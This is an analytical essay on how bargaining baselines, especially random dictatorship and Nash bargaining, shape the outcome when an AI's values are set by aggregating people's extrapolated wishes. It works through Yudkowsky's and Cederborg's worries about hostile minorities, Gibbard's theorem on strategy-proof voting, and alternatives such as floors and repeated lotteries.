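Yudkowsky calls parties who would harm others if they won the lottery "spoilants". They genuinely want the opposite of what other people want, or they want something that happens to be about as bad as possible for others. The second kind needn't feel any malice. Elsewhere in the article, he imagines ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. Someone with that ideal would be a spoilant to anyone who wants to live.

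The note assumes that it is much easier to make people's lives terrible than wonderful. Resources that could create at most 1 unit of utility for a person, compared with nothing, could create −100 units if someone used them against that person. Suppose 1% of people would create this kind of hell for everyone but themselves. Yudkowsky concludes that, from a random-dictator baseline, this 1% "can steal the entire future".

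He says this is more than enough reason not to start negotiations from this baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't have tried anyway.

### What ordinary people would accept

The arithmetic behind the note is simple. Let heaven be worth 1 to an ordinary person, nothing 0 and hell −100. The lottery gives a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, so its value is

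$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

An ordinary person would therefore rather let the hostile group have all the resources, which is worth 0, than face the lottery. With 1% of people hostile, this is true whenever hell is more than 99 times as bad as heaven is good.

The calculation also assumes that every other winner would create heaven for everyone. If an ordinary winner's rule were worth only half as much as heaven to the losers, a hell 50 times as bad would be enough.

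Yudkowsky is right about what ordinary people would accept, but they might not have to accept it, because the hostile group wants a deal too. Suppose the group values having all the resources, without hell, half as much as it values hell. Its 1% chance of creating hell is then worth the same to it as 2% of the resources for certain. Both sides would prefer any deal that gives the hostile group between 2% and 100% of the resources to the lottery. If the hostile group can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gets everything. If the ordinary people can make one, the hostile group gets 2%. Nash's formula picks a point in between, which the parliament has no rule for doing.

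### What Nash bargaining selects

Neither Yudkowsky nor Cederborg works out the Nash solution, so the formula and figures below are a new calculation. Suppose a hostile group with a share $p$ of the population bargains with ordinary people who all want the same things, and both groups value resources in proportion to the amount. Each group's share of the population is both its chance of winning the lottery and its exponent in the Nash product.

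| Outcome | Utility to ordinary people | Utility to the hostile group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people get all the resources | 1 | 0 |
| The hostile group gets all the resources, without hell | 0 | $t$ |
| Hell | $-h$ | 1 |

The baseline is $1 - p - ph$ for ordinary people and $p$ for the hostile group. If the hostile group gets a fraction $y$ of the resources, the Nash product is

$$(ty - p)^{p}\,\bigl(p(1+h) - y\bigr)^{1-p}$$

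The hostile group's gain is zero at $y = p/t$, the least it would accept. The ordinary people's gain is zero at $y = p(1+h)$, the most they would give up. As in the earlier examples with a straight edge, each side gets a fraction of this range equal to its exponent, so

$$y = \frac{p}{t} + p\left(p(1+h) - \frac{p}{t}\right) = p^2(1+h) + \frac{p(1-p)}{t}$$

If this is more than 1, the hostile group gets everything. A merely selfish group would have $h = 0$ and $t = 1$, so it would get its proportional share, $p$.

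The next table shows how much a hostile 1% would get. Each of the last three columns is for a different value of $t$.

| How bad hell is ($h$) | Ordinary baseline | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.1$ | $t = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.01 | 3% | 11% | 51% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | Everything | Everything | Everything |

With Yudkowsky's numbers and $t = 0.5$, the hostile group gets 3% of the future, which is three times what a selfish group of the same size would get but far from everything. To get everything, the group would need a hell about 9,800 times as bad as heaven is good. Ordinary people are willing to give up everything once $h$ reaches about $1/p$, but under Nash bargaining they do so only when $h$ is close to $1/p^2$.

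The difference comes from the exponents. Counting group size twice hurt small minorities in the earlier examples, but here it protects the majority. A group with 1% of the exponents gets only 1% of the range it is bargaining over. If the two groups had equal exponents, the hostile group would get just over half of the resources instead of 3%.

The danger also grows quickly with the group's size because of the squared term. If $h$ is 100 and $t$ is 0.5, a hostile 5% gets 35% of the resources, and a hostile group of just over 9% gets everything.

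The result doesn't depend much on how ordinary people value resources. If they valued resources by the square root of the amount, as Ben did, the hostile 1% would get about 4% instead of 3%. If ordinary people each wanted resources only for themselves, the hostile 1% would still get about 3%, assuming that a selfish winner would leave everyone else with nothing and that hell is 100 times as bad as an equal share is good.

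Across the table, the hostile group gets more resources the less it cares about them, because someone who mostly wants others to suffer needs a very large transfer to give that up. If $h$ is 100 and $t$ is below about 0.0099, no transfer would satisfy both sides, so the two groups would hold the lottery, with a 1% chance of hell.

A comment on Cederborg's post gives a smaller example, in which five people divide a cake and one of them is a sadist who likes spanking the others. If being spanked is four times as bad for the others as having the cake is good, and $t$ is 0.5, the sadist gets 52% of the cake instead of 20%. If being spanked is 16 times as bad, he gets all of it.

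The advantage comes from being more hostile than everyone else. If two equally large groups each wanted to create hell for the other, both would have a baseline of −49.5 when $h$ is 100. Both would badly want a deal, but neither would have more leverage, so they would split the resources equally.

### Punishment instead of resources

Cederborg's fanatics want a punishment rather than resources, but the same calculation applies. Suppose the lesser punishment is worth $-\ell$ to the heretics and $s$ to the fanatics, and the maximum punishment is worth $-h$ and 1. Let $R$ be how many times further the maximum punishment is below the heretics' ideal than the lesser one is:

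$$R = \frac{1+h}{1+\ell}$$

If these punishments and the heretics' ideal are the only options, Nash bargaining gives the lesser punishment a probability of

$$p^2 R + \frac{p(1-p)}{s}$$

or makes it certain if this is more than 1.

If 1% of the population are fanatics, the heretics would accept a guaranteed lesser punishment once $R$ reaches 100. But if $s$ is 0.5, Nash bargaining at $R = 100$ gives the lesser punishment a probability of only 3%, and the heretics get their ideal the other 97% of the time. Nash bargaining makes the lesser punishment certain only when $R$ reaches about 9,800.

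Cederborg's conclusion therefore also holds under Nash bargaining, but it requires a much bigger gap between the two punishments, so whether the gap can be that big matters a lot.

### Would anyone still want this?

The parties to CEV are people as they would be if they knew more and had thought for longer, and perhaps nobody would still want to torture heretics after enough reflection. Arbital's example of someone who gives up on revenge after a long talk supports this hope.

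Cederborg thinks his fanatics differ from people with a grudge because they believe that heretics morally deserve punishment and that an AI that let heretics off would be unethical. One commenter suggested letting people have all knowledge of their existence deleted from other people's minds. Cederborg replied that this wouldn't change what the fanatics want, which is for the AI to punish every heretic, including those they have never heard of.

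Better information could even make some people more hostile. Cederborg imagines two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose all suffering. Todd means it. Jeff actually cares that people have the right morality, and he believes everyone would want to protect animals if they knew the facts. If he learned that most people would still eat meat after learning about factory farming and having time to reflect, he would decide that they are bad people who deserve punishment. Nobody could tell the two men apart in an ordinary political debate, but Cederborg argues that the parliament would give one Jeff far more power than a large number of Todds.

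Nobody has direct evidence of what people would want after this much reflection, so it is hard to say who is right. But reflection doesn't have to work on everyone to be useful. If it changed the minds of 99 out of 100 hostile people, a hostile 1% of the population would shrink to one person in 10,000. With $h$ at 100 and $t$ at 0.5, Nash bargaining would then give the remaining hostile people about 0.02% of the resources instead of 3%. They would get everything only if hell were nearly 100 million times as bad as heaven is good.

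That protection disappears if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, because a large enough $h$ makes up for any small $p$.

### How bad can an outcome be?

The commenter who suggested deleting knowledge of people's existence also compared the thought experiment to Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets you to do what they want by claiming a tiny chance of enormous consequences. The commenter thought unbounded utilities don't represent human preferences well. If utilities have a floor, the lesser and maximum punishments could both be close to it, and people would have no reason to accept the lesser punishment to avoid the maximum one.

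Cederborg replied that a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is too large to call a Pascal's mugging. He conceded that the heretics wouldn't agree to the lesser punishment if it were already close to the worst possible outcome for them. But he doubted that it would be, because it contains only things the heretics can comprehend, and a capable AI without that limit could always devise something far worse. He compared this to a war between two equally clever AIs, one of which can use only strategies that a human could understand. He said he would bet on the other one, even if it started with far fewer tanks.

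This is a good argument that an AI could make things worse, but it doesn't show that people's utilities would keep falling at the same rate. In the theory of utility behind Nash's formula, $h$ represents which gambles a person would accept. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, you would settle for nothing rather than take a gamble on heaven with more than a 1-in-101 chance of hell. If it is 10,000 times as bad, you would refuse the gamble at anything more than a 1-in-10,001 chance. Someone who takes eternal torture seriously might well make that choice, but other people might not, however inventive the AI was.

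The floor has less effect on what people would accept than on what Nash bargaining selects. Suppose nothing can be more than 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good. With 1% fanatics, the lottery is worth −9.01 to ordinary people, where heaven is worth 1, so they would still accept a guaranteed punishment nine times as bad as heaven is good. The fanatics can therefore get around a floor by asking for something milder. But if they valued this punishment at $s = 0.5$, Nash bargaining would give it a probability of only about 3%. With the same floor and $s$, no punishment worse than nothing could be guaranteed under Nash bargaining.

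The note's factor of 100 is also an assumption. If the worst outcome were only as bad as the best one is good, a hostile 1% with $t$ at 0.5 would still get 2% of the resources, twice its proportional share, because it would refuse anything less.

### The later posts and the responses

In *A short summary of what I have been posting about on LessWrong* (2024), Cederborg writes that nobody noticed this feature of the parliament for more than a decade, and that successfully building such an AI would have led to an outcome "massively worse than extinction". He takes this as evidence that proposed AI goals need much more careful study before anyone builds an AI to pursue them.

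The phrase "more than a decade" is a little misleading. It is true if you count from Bostrom's 2009 post, but Yudkowsky didn't apply the parliament to humanity until 2016, seven years before Cederborg's post.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) explains why the problem was easy to miss. It would be very surprising if someone trying to work out what is right gave credence to a moral theory that calls for hurting the other theories they find plausible, though such a theory is possible and would dominate Bostrom's parliament. Among billions of people, however, some are certain to want to hurt others. An intuition that was reasonable for moral theories therefore failed when Yudkowsky applied the same procedure to people.

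The 2025 post also extends the argument to any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV. Cederborg argues that such an AI adopts preferences about each person without giving that person any meaningful say in which ones. He proposes ignoring preferences about a person unless they express concern for her or she approves of them. He doesn't think removing the lottery would be enough. If 51% of people agreed about everything and thought it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49%, an AI that always followed the majority would hurt them, even though the majority barely cared. In ordinary politics, the risk of a civil war would probably deter the majority.

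This wider claim needs more support than the original one. The thought experiment shows that a particular baseline rewards hostility, not that every way of combining people's wishes does so to a dangerous degree.

In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024), Cederborg and Chi support the call for more research. They say that no research project is dedicated to this kind of work and call the neglect a serious mistake. Chi mainly helped make Cederborg's ideas easier to follow. According to the authorship note, she disagrees with some details and isn't sure what she would endorse on reflection.

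One commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* agreed that people should analyze possible goals well before using them, but thought Cederborg had chosen the wrong ones. The commenter expects the first human-level general AIs to follow instructions, which is easier to achieve than giving them the right values. Cederborg replied that an instruction-following AI wouldn't settle the matter, since someone could still build an AI that acts on humanity's combined wishes later. Arbital also says that CEV is far too difficult for a first attempt, and suggests it for a project's second AI, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate dangers.

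The commenter who suggested the cake example was already suspicious of proposals like CEV, so the original post didn't change their mind much. They cited Yudkowsky's note as evidence that the post had changed other people's minds, but doubted that a real superintelligence's final goals would be nearly as neat and easy to analyze as the parliament's.

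## Whether an equal chance to rule is impartial

Someone could accept that the lottery rewards hostility and penalizes caution, and still defend it as an impartial starting point. Everyone has the same chance of being chosen, and hostile people do well because of what they want and how much others dread it.

This defense has considerable merit. If two strangers swapped lottery tickets, nobody's baseline would change. A head of state, a shepherd and an engineer who built the AI each have one chance in eight billion of ruling. A baseline that copied today's balance of power would give the engineers, or their employers, far more influence.

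The lottery also has no default outcome. If the baseline were whatever happens when the AI does nothing, people who like the world as it is would start with most of what they want, and anyone who wanted change would have to offer them something in return. In the lottery, people who want things to stay the same have to win the draw or make a deal, like everyone else.

Random dictatorship also doesn't require anyone to compare one person's utility with another's. Maximizing total utility would require someone to choose how to convert between a monk's utility scale and a hedonist's, and that choice would largely determine which of them got his way.

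An argument on Arbital for giving everyone equal standing also applies to random dictatorship. Before anyone knows what the AI will conclude, Alice has no good way to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that it should follow her extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's. They would agree only if they expected to side with Alice more often than with Bob, and then they might as well ask for everyone's wishes to count.

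However, a worst-case baseline also doesn't depend on names, power or the status quo, and it needs no comparisons between people. Preferring the lottery on grounds of impartiality therefore requires a property that the worst case lacks, and voting theory may supply one.

### A vote that nobody can game

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered every voting method in which people rank the options, without ties, and the rankings determine each option's chance of winning. He called a method strategy-proof if nobody can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking.

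He gave three examples. In the first, random dictatorship, you draw one ballot from a hat and enact its first choice. In the second, you draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. In the third, you toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use. Under random dictatorship, lying never helps, because your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then you want your real favorite at the top.

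Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof method is a random mixture of methods that ignore all ballots but one and methods under which only two fixed options can ever win. If there are at least three options and the method must also satisfy unanimity, meaning that an option never wins if everybody ranks some other option above it, only random mixtures of dictatorships remain. Gibbard credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein.

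The proof first rules out methods that can choose only between two fixed options. Everyone might prefer a third option to both, and unanimity then forbids either from winning. Next, suppose a method counts only Ana's ballot and sometimes picks y although she prefers x. It would still sometimes pick y if everyone else preferred x too, because their ballots make no difference, and unanimity forbids that. So Ana must always get her favorite.

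A permanent dictator also passes these tests. But if all voters must have the same influence, the only method left is to give each an equal chance of deciding.

This is useful to a defender of the baseline, at least when nobody's ballot has ties, because parties who can't agree need some way to settle the matter. But Gibbard himself called his three examples "unattractive", and he thought any mixture of this kind "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions.

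The incentive to report preferences honestly also disappears once the parties start to bargain. Suppose a coin decides between your favorite and mine, and each of us values our own favorite at 1, the other's at 0, and some compromise at 0.7. The coin flip is worth 0.5 to each of us, so we would both rather have the compromise. Gibbard proved that if a strategy-proof method never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one, the same person must always decide.

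That proof covers ballots that rank options, whereas Nash's formula uses utilities. A new calculation shows that a party can also gain by lying under Nash's formula. In the earlier example with options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), two equally weighted parties bargain from the random-dictator baseline and settle on the compromise. If the second party claims to value the compromise at only 0.5, the formula selects that party's favorite with probability one in seven and the compromise otherwise. By the parties' true utilities, the liar's expected value rises from 0.7 to about 0.74, while the first party's falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If both parties tell the same lie, the compromise appears no better than the random-dictator baseline, and they may lose it.

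An AI might see through such lies, as it might see through bluffs about risk, and Newberry and Ord suggest that the designer of an imaginary parliament can sidestep the problem of dishonest voting. Gibbard's theorem is a reason to hold the lottery when people might misreport what they want, because the lottery rewards honesty, but it gives little support to using the lottery as a baseline when nobody can lie.

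### When a lottery is fair

Philosophers have defended lotteries on other grounds. John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, one has to go without. Tossing a coin is fairer than simply choosing, because it gives each patient an equal chance of getting the medicine, which partly substitutes for the medicine itself.

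Much of what a powerful AI could hand out, such as land, energy and stars, is easier to divide than a dose of medicine. Two people with equal claims to 100 units can take 50 each, so they don't need an equal chance at all 100. Some questions must be settled the same way for everybody, such as whether anyone anywhere may keep animals for food. But it is much less clear that a person has a claim to settle such a question for eight billion others than that a patient has a claim to medicine.

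There is also a case for the lottery as a voting method. *Lottery Voting* (2010), a short blog note, calls a 1984 article by Akhil Reed Amar the most notable philosophical discussion. In 2010, Ben Saunders defended the method as democratic. Every voter has the same chance of deciding, and a permanent minority, which would lose every majority vote, sometimes gets its way.

That benefit depends on having many votes. If a country drew one ballot a week for twenty years, a 10% minority would decide about a hundred laws. A single draw for an AI's values would give the same minority a 10% chance of deciding everything, with no later draws. And if the lottery is only a baseline for bargaining, nobody ever gets a turn to rule. The minority's equal chance becomes a bargaining position, and its value depends on how the minority feels about risk and how the other possible winners would treat it.

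Equal chances also take no account of how much each side has at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine, 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism, and likes vegetarian food almost as much. They think it might well be appropriate for this person not to eat meat. The lottery gives meat a 60% chance, and it would do the same in a group of ten people if six slightly preferred meat and four were horrified by it. Nash bargaining over that one question doesn't help, because there is nothing to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that you can't easily account for stakes without making the comparisons that the lottery avoids.

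*Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a forum post, proposes choosing a moral theory at random and following it. One commenter objected that this ignores stakes. Another replied that considering stakes can also seem unfair, as when a pushy friend always decides where the group eats. That is a fair point about dinner, where the friend may be exaggerating, but it is weaker if the AI knows that the four people really are horrified.

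Even in simple cases, equal concern doesn't pick out one procedure. In 1977, John Taurek argued that someone who can save either one person or five others should toss a coin, which gives each person a 50% chance. His critics would save the five. A third option is to draw one of the six names and save that person's group, which gives the five a five-sixths chance. None of the three policies depends on who the people are, and Taurek and his critics both claimed to show equal concern for each person.

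### Who gets a ticket

Before anyone can have an equal chance, someone has to decide who is in the draw. Yudkowsky's article on CEV counts every living human equally. A commenter under the article doubted that this was the obvious choice and imagined five people with different proposals:

- Alice wants equal weight for every living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
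- Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to current influence.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations.

Alice, Bob and Dennis all want equality among the entrants on their lists, so an appeal to equality can't settle which list to use. The lists produce very different lotteries. Probably more than 100 billion people have lived and died, so on Dennis's list the living would hold fewer than one in ten tickets. If Bob's list included the $10^{19}$ or so insects alive at any time, all humans together would have less than one chance in a billion.

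Yudkowsky defends Alice's list. He argues that the AI will still protect animals left out of the draw if people would care about them after enough reflection. Including animals directly might lock in a mistake, and animals' extrapolated wishes could be very strange. People could bring in the dead in the same way, and the dead can't complain if they don't. Yudkowsky does include young children and uncontacted tribes, since they will be present in the future, and ignoring powerless living people seems worse to him than ignoring powerless dead ones.

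These are sensible reasons for a simple rule, but they concern convenience and who is around to object. They don't show that only the living are owed a chance. Relying on other people's concern can also leave those without a chance poorly protected. Yudkowsky thinks it fair that people who care about animals should use some of their bargaining strength on the animals' behalf. But from the random-dictator baseline, a small group of activists facing a united majority may not have enough strength to protect them.

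The commenter also questioned the purpose of equal weights. If the aim is to stop people from fighting over AI, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Giving everyone one ticket in eight billion would take away most of the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator. More wealth for everyone would make this loss easier to accept for people who just want happy, normal lives, but not for people who care what happens in the rest of the world. The commenter didn't claim to have a neat alternative. A well-meaning dictator of the world could divide all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people could justifiably object to either.

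Even with a settled list of people, the designer could give tickets to value systems instead. Suppose 90 out of 100 people share one value system and 10 share another. One ticket per person gives the value systems chances of 90% and 10%, while one ticket per value system gives each a 50% chance. These two kinds of equality are easy to confuse. *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty* lists as an advantage that "every theory gets an equal chance", but in its own example the three theories have chances of 1%, 30.42% and 68.58%, in line with the person's confidence in each.

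Counting creeds also requires a way to tell them apart. If the larger creed split into ten sects over a point of ritual, the sects would hold ten of the eleven tickets, and the smaller creed's chance would fall from 50% to about 9%. Newberry and Ord describe the same flaw in the rule of following whichever moral theory you find most likely. Someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10% sure of egoism would follow egoism. Their parliament avoids the problem because delegates vote as individuals, so it doesn't matter how you group them.

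For a value system in a population, the only equivalent of credence is the number of people who hold it, so trying to weight value systems sensibly leads back to counting people. This is a good argument for one ticket per person, although followers of a creed could then gain it more tickets by raising more children before the list of ticket holders closes.

### What a plan to share costs

Suppose only two people, S and G, are on the list, and each has a 50% chance of winning. S values all resources equally and would take everything. G most wants an even split, so a share of $x$ is worth $2x$ to G up to one half, and G wants no more. The calculations below are new.

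If S wins, S gets 1 and G gets 0. If G wins, S gets half the resources, worth 0.5 to S, and G gets the outcome it likes best, worth 1. The baselines are

$$d_S = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75, \qquad d_G = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

S won't accept less than three-quarters of the resources, and G won't accept less than a quarter. These minimums add up to all the resources, so there is nothing left to bargain over, and G ends up with a quarter. The table compares this with two other versions of G.

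| What G would do after winning | Baseline (S, G) | Share in the agreement (S, G) |
|---|---|---|
| Take everything, valuing every unit equally | (0.5, 0.5) | 50%, 50% |
| Take half and leave the rest unused | (0.5, 0.5) | 62.5%, 37.5% |
| Take half and give S the rest | (0.75, 0.5) | 75%, 25% |

If disagreement left both of them with zero utility, the result would be an even split in every row.

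In the first row, the greedy G gets an even split. In the second row, G loses an eighth of the resources because a share above one half is worth nothing extra to it, which weakens its position as caution weakened Ben's. In the third row, the generous G wants an even split but loses another eighth, only because it would have been kind to S. S can count on that kindness without a deal, so it bargains upward from there, though it has offered nothing similar in return.

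The same thing happens in a large population. Suppose everyone has one ticket, and a fraction $g$ of people are generous and would divide everything equally. They value their own share in proportion to its size, up to an equal share, and want no more. The rest are like S. A selfish person's ticket is worth a whole equal share to its owner, while a generous person's ticket benefits everyone equally. Generous people therefore expect $g$ of an equal share each, and selfish people expect $1+g$. If 90% of people are generous, the generous expect 0.9 of an equal share and the selfish 1.9. If only 10% are generous, these amounts fall to 0.1 and 1.1.

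G wanted the two of them to be equal, and by G's standards three-quarters for S is only half as good as an even split. So S's gain is a loss to G, even though G is generous and cares about others. It may not be a loss to someone who simply loves S and is glad to see S with more.

The lottery is impartial between S and G in the sense that if they swapped wishes, they would swap shares. The same holds for everyone on whatever list the designer chose. But if impartiality means equal regard for how things turn out for each person, it is hard to see why S should have three times as much as G just because G would have shared and S wouldn't.

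Yudkowsky's article describes a fallback plan for CEV that uses the same fact about people in the opposite way. He considers the case where 90% of humanity would, even after reflection, accept a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. If the project's contributors, judged by their extrapolated wishes, would reject what humanity as a whole would choose, the AI would repeat the process without anyone who, given unchecked power, wouldn't care about other people's wishes or welfare. Yudkowsky argues that those people would have no grounds for complaint, because if it is all right to act unilaterally, everyone else may unilaterally leave them out. If only S and G were on the list, the fallback would exclude S and let G decide, and S would still get half.

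## Altering the lottery or replacing it

Leaving people like S out of the draw changes who can win. A designer could instead keep everyone in the draw and limit what the winner may do.

### A floor under the losers

Economists call one version of this conditional random dictatorship. Each party has the same chance of dictating the outcome, but a dictator can't leave the others worse off than if they had walked away. Salamanca, in *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, gives the example of a seller with an object that is worth nothing to her and $10 to the only possible buyer. If she wins the draw, she charges $10, which leaves the buyer no worse off than if he bought nothing. If he wins, he pays nothing, so the average price is $5.

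A floor deals well with hostile parties. Bargaining from the unlimited lottery gave the hostile 1% of people 3% of the resources. That result assumed that hell was 100 times as bad for others as having all the resources was good, and that the hostile group valued having all the resources half as much as putting others in hell.

Suppose that no winner may leave anyone worse off than having nothing. A hostile winner would then take all the resources but do no further harm. The lottery is worth 99% of the resources to ordinary people and 1% to the hostile group, so there is nothing left to bargain over. The hostile group gets 1%, however bad hell would have been. This calculation and the others below without a named source are new.

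Floors also help cautious and generous people. When Ana and Ben's fallback was a coin flip for 100 units, Ben got only 36.9 because he was cautious. If the winner had to leave the loser 10 units, Ben would get 44.9, and a floor of 25 units would give him 48.3. The generous G got only 25% because S could count on G to share. A floor of 25% would raise G's share to 37.5%.

The drawback is that somebody has to set the floor, which is much like choosing a disagreement point. In the sale, the floor is what happens without a trade. For larger groups, Salamanca works it out in stages. The dictator must leave the others at least what they could get by holding the same kind of lottery among themselves. The floors in that lottery come from still smaller groups, and so on down to individuals.

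Someone still has to specify what each individual could get alone. A buyer who can go to a second seller has a better fallback than one who can't. With a powerful AI, the engineers who built it might get nearly everything alone, and most other people would get whatever the engineers left them.

Using an empty world as the floor can also favor hostile parties, though it looks more neutral. Suppose the zealots prefer an empty world to one full of happy heretics. If their pleasure is proportional to how badly the heretics do, an empty world is worth about 0.01 to them, on a scale where hell is worth 1. Any ordinary winner would have to give them about 2% of the resources to bring them up to that floor, and their share in the agreement would rise back to 3%.

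Soileau's version of the lottery doesn't need a floor, because it requires the winner to help the loser only when helping leaves the winner no worse off. This protects people from careless winners. But a zealot would be worse off by his own standards if he spared heretics, so the rule lets him punish them.

### Ignoring some of the winner's wishes

The zealots would lose their claim to an empty world if the floor covered only what happens to them, and not how they feel about what happens to others. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* makes a similar distinction between preferences. Under its rule, a preference about any person the AI serves counts only if it shows concern for that person or that person would approve of counting it.

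This rule removes a hostile group's wish for others to suffer, so the group would just take the resources if it won the lottery, and its share of the agreement would fall from 3% to 1%. Any zealots who want only punishment would become indifferent among all outcomes, so their effect on the baseline would depend on how the designer breaks ties. Under Soileau's rule, they would leave everything to other people.

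It is hard to decide which preferences are about Steve. Suppose he runs a pig farm and an activist wants the AI to close it. The activist is concerned for the pigs, but Steve would lose his farm against his will. If "about" is read broadly, the parliament ignores the activist's preference and still counts Steve's wish to keep pigs. If it is read narrowly, the activist's preference counts, but a zealot could then get his own counted by claiming that he only wants a world without heresy.

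Cederborg says that many designs fit the rule, and that almost any common-sense reading of it would remove the threat of maximum punishment. That is probably true of his fanatics, who want to hurt particular people. It is less clear for someone who wants the AI to create new minds and make them suffer, because the rule protects only the people the AI was set up to serve. Anyone who cared about those minds would still have reason to fear the lottery.

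Not everyone would accept the rule, either. Cederborg doesn't expect to persuade his imagined Bob, who hates all humans and wants as many of them as possible to suffer. Cederborg also calls this kind of protection necessary but not sufficient, and says that an AI with it would no longer just be doing what a group wants.

Yudkowsky's fallback plan for CEV removes people instead of preferences. In the hostile example, the group would get nothing unless other people chose to give it something. The fallback also helps G by giving G and S half each. Under Cederborg's rule, S keeps 75%, since a wish to own everything isn't obviously a wish about G.

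But the fallback requires judging every person. In the dictator games described earlier, people gave nothing 36% of the time. If a similar proportion of humanity would ignore everyone else's welfare even after reflection, more than a third of people would lose their say and have to rely on the goodwill of the rest.

### Repeating the lottery

Repeating the lottery raises what everyone can count on without changing the winner's wishes. In Soileau's version, anyone who quits the bargaining in the fourth round can still fall back on the third round's lottery. Soileau proves that each round at least halves the range of outcomes still in dispute, so less than a thousandth of the original range is left after ten rounds.

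In *Generalized Raiffa solutions*, Diskin, Koppel and Samet (2011) define a family of similar procedures for any number of parties. At each step, a rule sets a new disagreement point.

Repeating the lottery barely changes the results for hostile or cautious parties. Ben ends up with 37.0 units instead of 36.9, and the hostile group still gets about 3% of the resources. The first lottery includes the threat of hell, and every later round builds on the concessions it produced.

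Repeating the lottery removes waste. In a variation on Salamanca's sale, the seller pays a 60% tax on anything she receives above $5. If she dictates the price, she charges $10 and keeps $7. If the buyer dictates it, he pays nothing and gains $10. The lottery is worth $3.50 to her and $5 to him, but a price of $5 would give them $5 each. A second round leads to a price of $4.25, the same price Nash's formula gives with the lottery as the baseline.

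Both $4.25 and $5 are too low to be taxed, but the tax still costs the seller 75 cents because it lowers what she could get as dictator. Salamanca restores the $5 price by adding imaginary outcomes that cancel the effect of the tax. With those included, the lottery gives each side $5 on average. Each side could already get $5 without them, so by Nash's fourth axiom that should still be the answer when they are removed. Nash's formula also gives $5 when the baseline is no trade, so the lottery no longer affects the price.

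Soileau uses the same axiom to justify discarding outcomes between rounds, but the finished procedure violates it. In the earlier example, where removing an unused option cut the first party's utility from 0.7 to 0.45, repeating the lottery gives the same results as Nash's formula.

The choice between repeated lotteries and Nash's product may depend on how much time the parties have. In *A Characterization of a Limit Solution for Finite Horizon Bargaining Problems*, Imai and Salonen (2011) study two people who bargain before a deadline, with the proposer chosen at random each time. When the deadline is very near, the outcome is close to the one that repeated lotteries approach. As the deadline moves further away, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash solution that reflects how the two people value time. An imagined bargain over AI values would have a deadline only if its designer chose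 to include one.

### Making the lottery unlikely

A designer could also keep the lottery but make it unlikely. *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, by Anbarci, Rong and Roy, considers two people who each state a demand. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for. If not, they usually get nothing, but there is a small chance that an arbitrator chooses one of the demands. Neither person knows which side the arbitrator favors.

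As the chance of arbitration shrinks toward zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution with a disagreement point where each side gets nothing. Each side's exponent is the probability that the arbitrator favors it. This result requires, among other conditions, that a complete breakdown become more likely the further apart the demands are.

In the limit, a party's chance of winning counts only as an exponent and doesn't also raise its baseline. This would remove the double counting that hurt small minorities. But if arbitration is almost certain, both sides demand as much as they can and never agree, according to earlier work that Anbarci and colleagues describe.

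In the hostile example, if failed talks led to the lottery 10% of the time and otherwise left both sides with nothing, the hostile group would get about 1.2% of the resources. This change has the same drawback as a floor, since someone has to decide what "nothing" means and why people would be left with it.

### Replacing the lottery

Once "nothing" is defined, the designer could use it as the disagreement point instead of the lottery. The next table compares "nothing", the lottery and the worst case as baselines in the hostile example. Each group's exponent is still its share of the population.

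| If there is no deal | Utility to ordinary people | Utility to the hostile group | Hostile group's share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides are left at zero | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Random dictatorship | −0.01 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Each side gets its lowest utility | −100 | 0 | 100% |

The hostile group's exponent entitles it to 1% of the range the two sides are bargaining over. In the first row, that range is all the resources. In the last row, it is 101 times the resources that exist, because ordinary people would give up that much to avoid hell, and 1% of that is more than everything. The hostile group therefore gets everything once hell is 99 times as bad as having all the resources is good. Under the lottery, hell would have to be about 9,800 times as bad.

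Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's more careful worst-case baseline counts only options on the Pareto frontier. It doesn't help here, because hell is the hostile group's favorite outcome and so is on the frontier. If all options count, the result depends on how bad an outcome the AI could produce for the hostile group. An outcome about half as bad for the group as hell is good for it would reduce the group's share from 100% to zero. The more careful version would exclude that outcome, because no one in the example wants it and so it isn't on the frontier.

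Another possible fallback is to let everyone use an equal share of resources if they disagree. This is based on the principle of proportional spending that Kaczmarek and colleagues apply to moral theories. Ana and Ben would start with 50 units each and stay there. Ben would lose nothing by being cautious, and G would get half.

Equal shares don't automatically protect people from hostile groups. Suppose the hostile 1% can use its 1% of the resources to make others suffer, with suffering proportional to the resources used. The baseline is then worth −0.01 to ordinary people and 0.01 to the hostile group, as under the lottery, and the hostile group gets 3%. It gets 1% only if nobody may use their share against others, a restriction that is another kind of floor.

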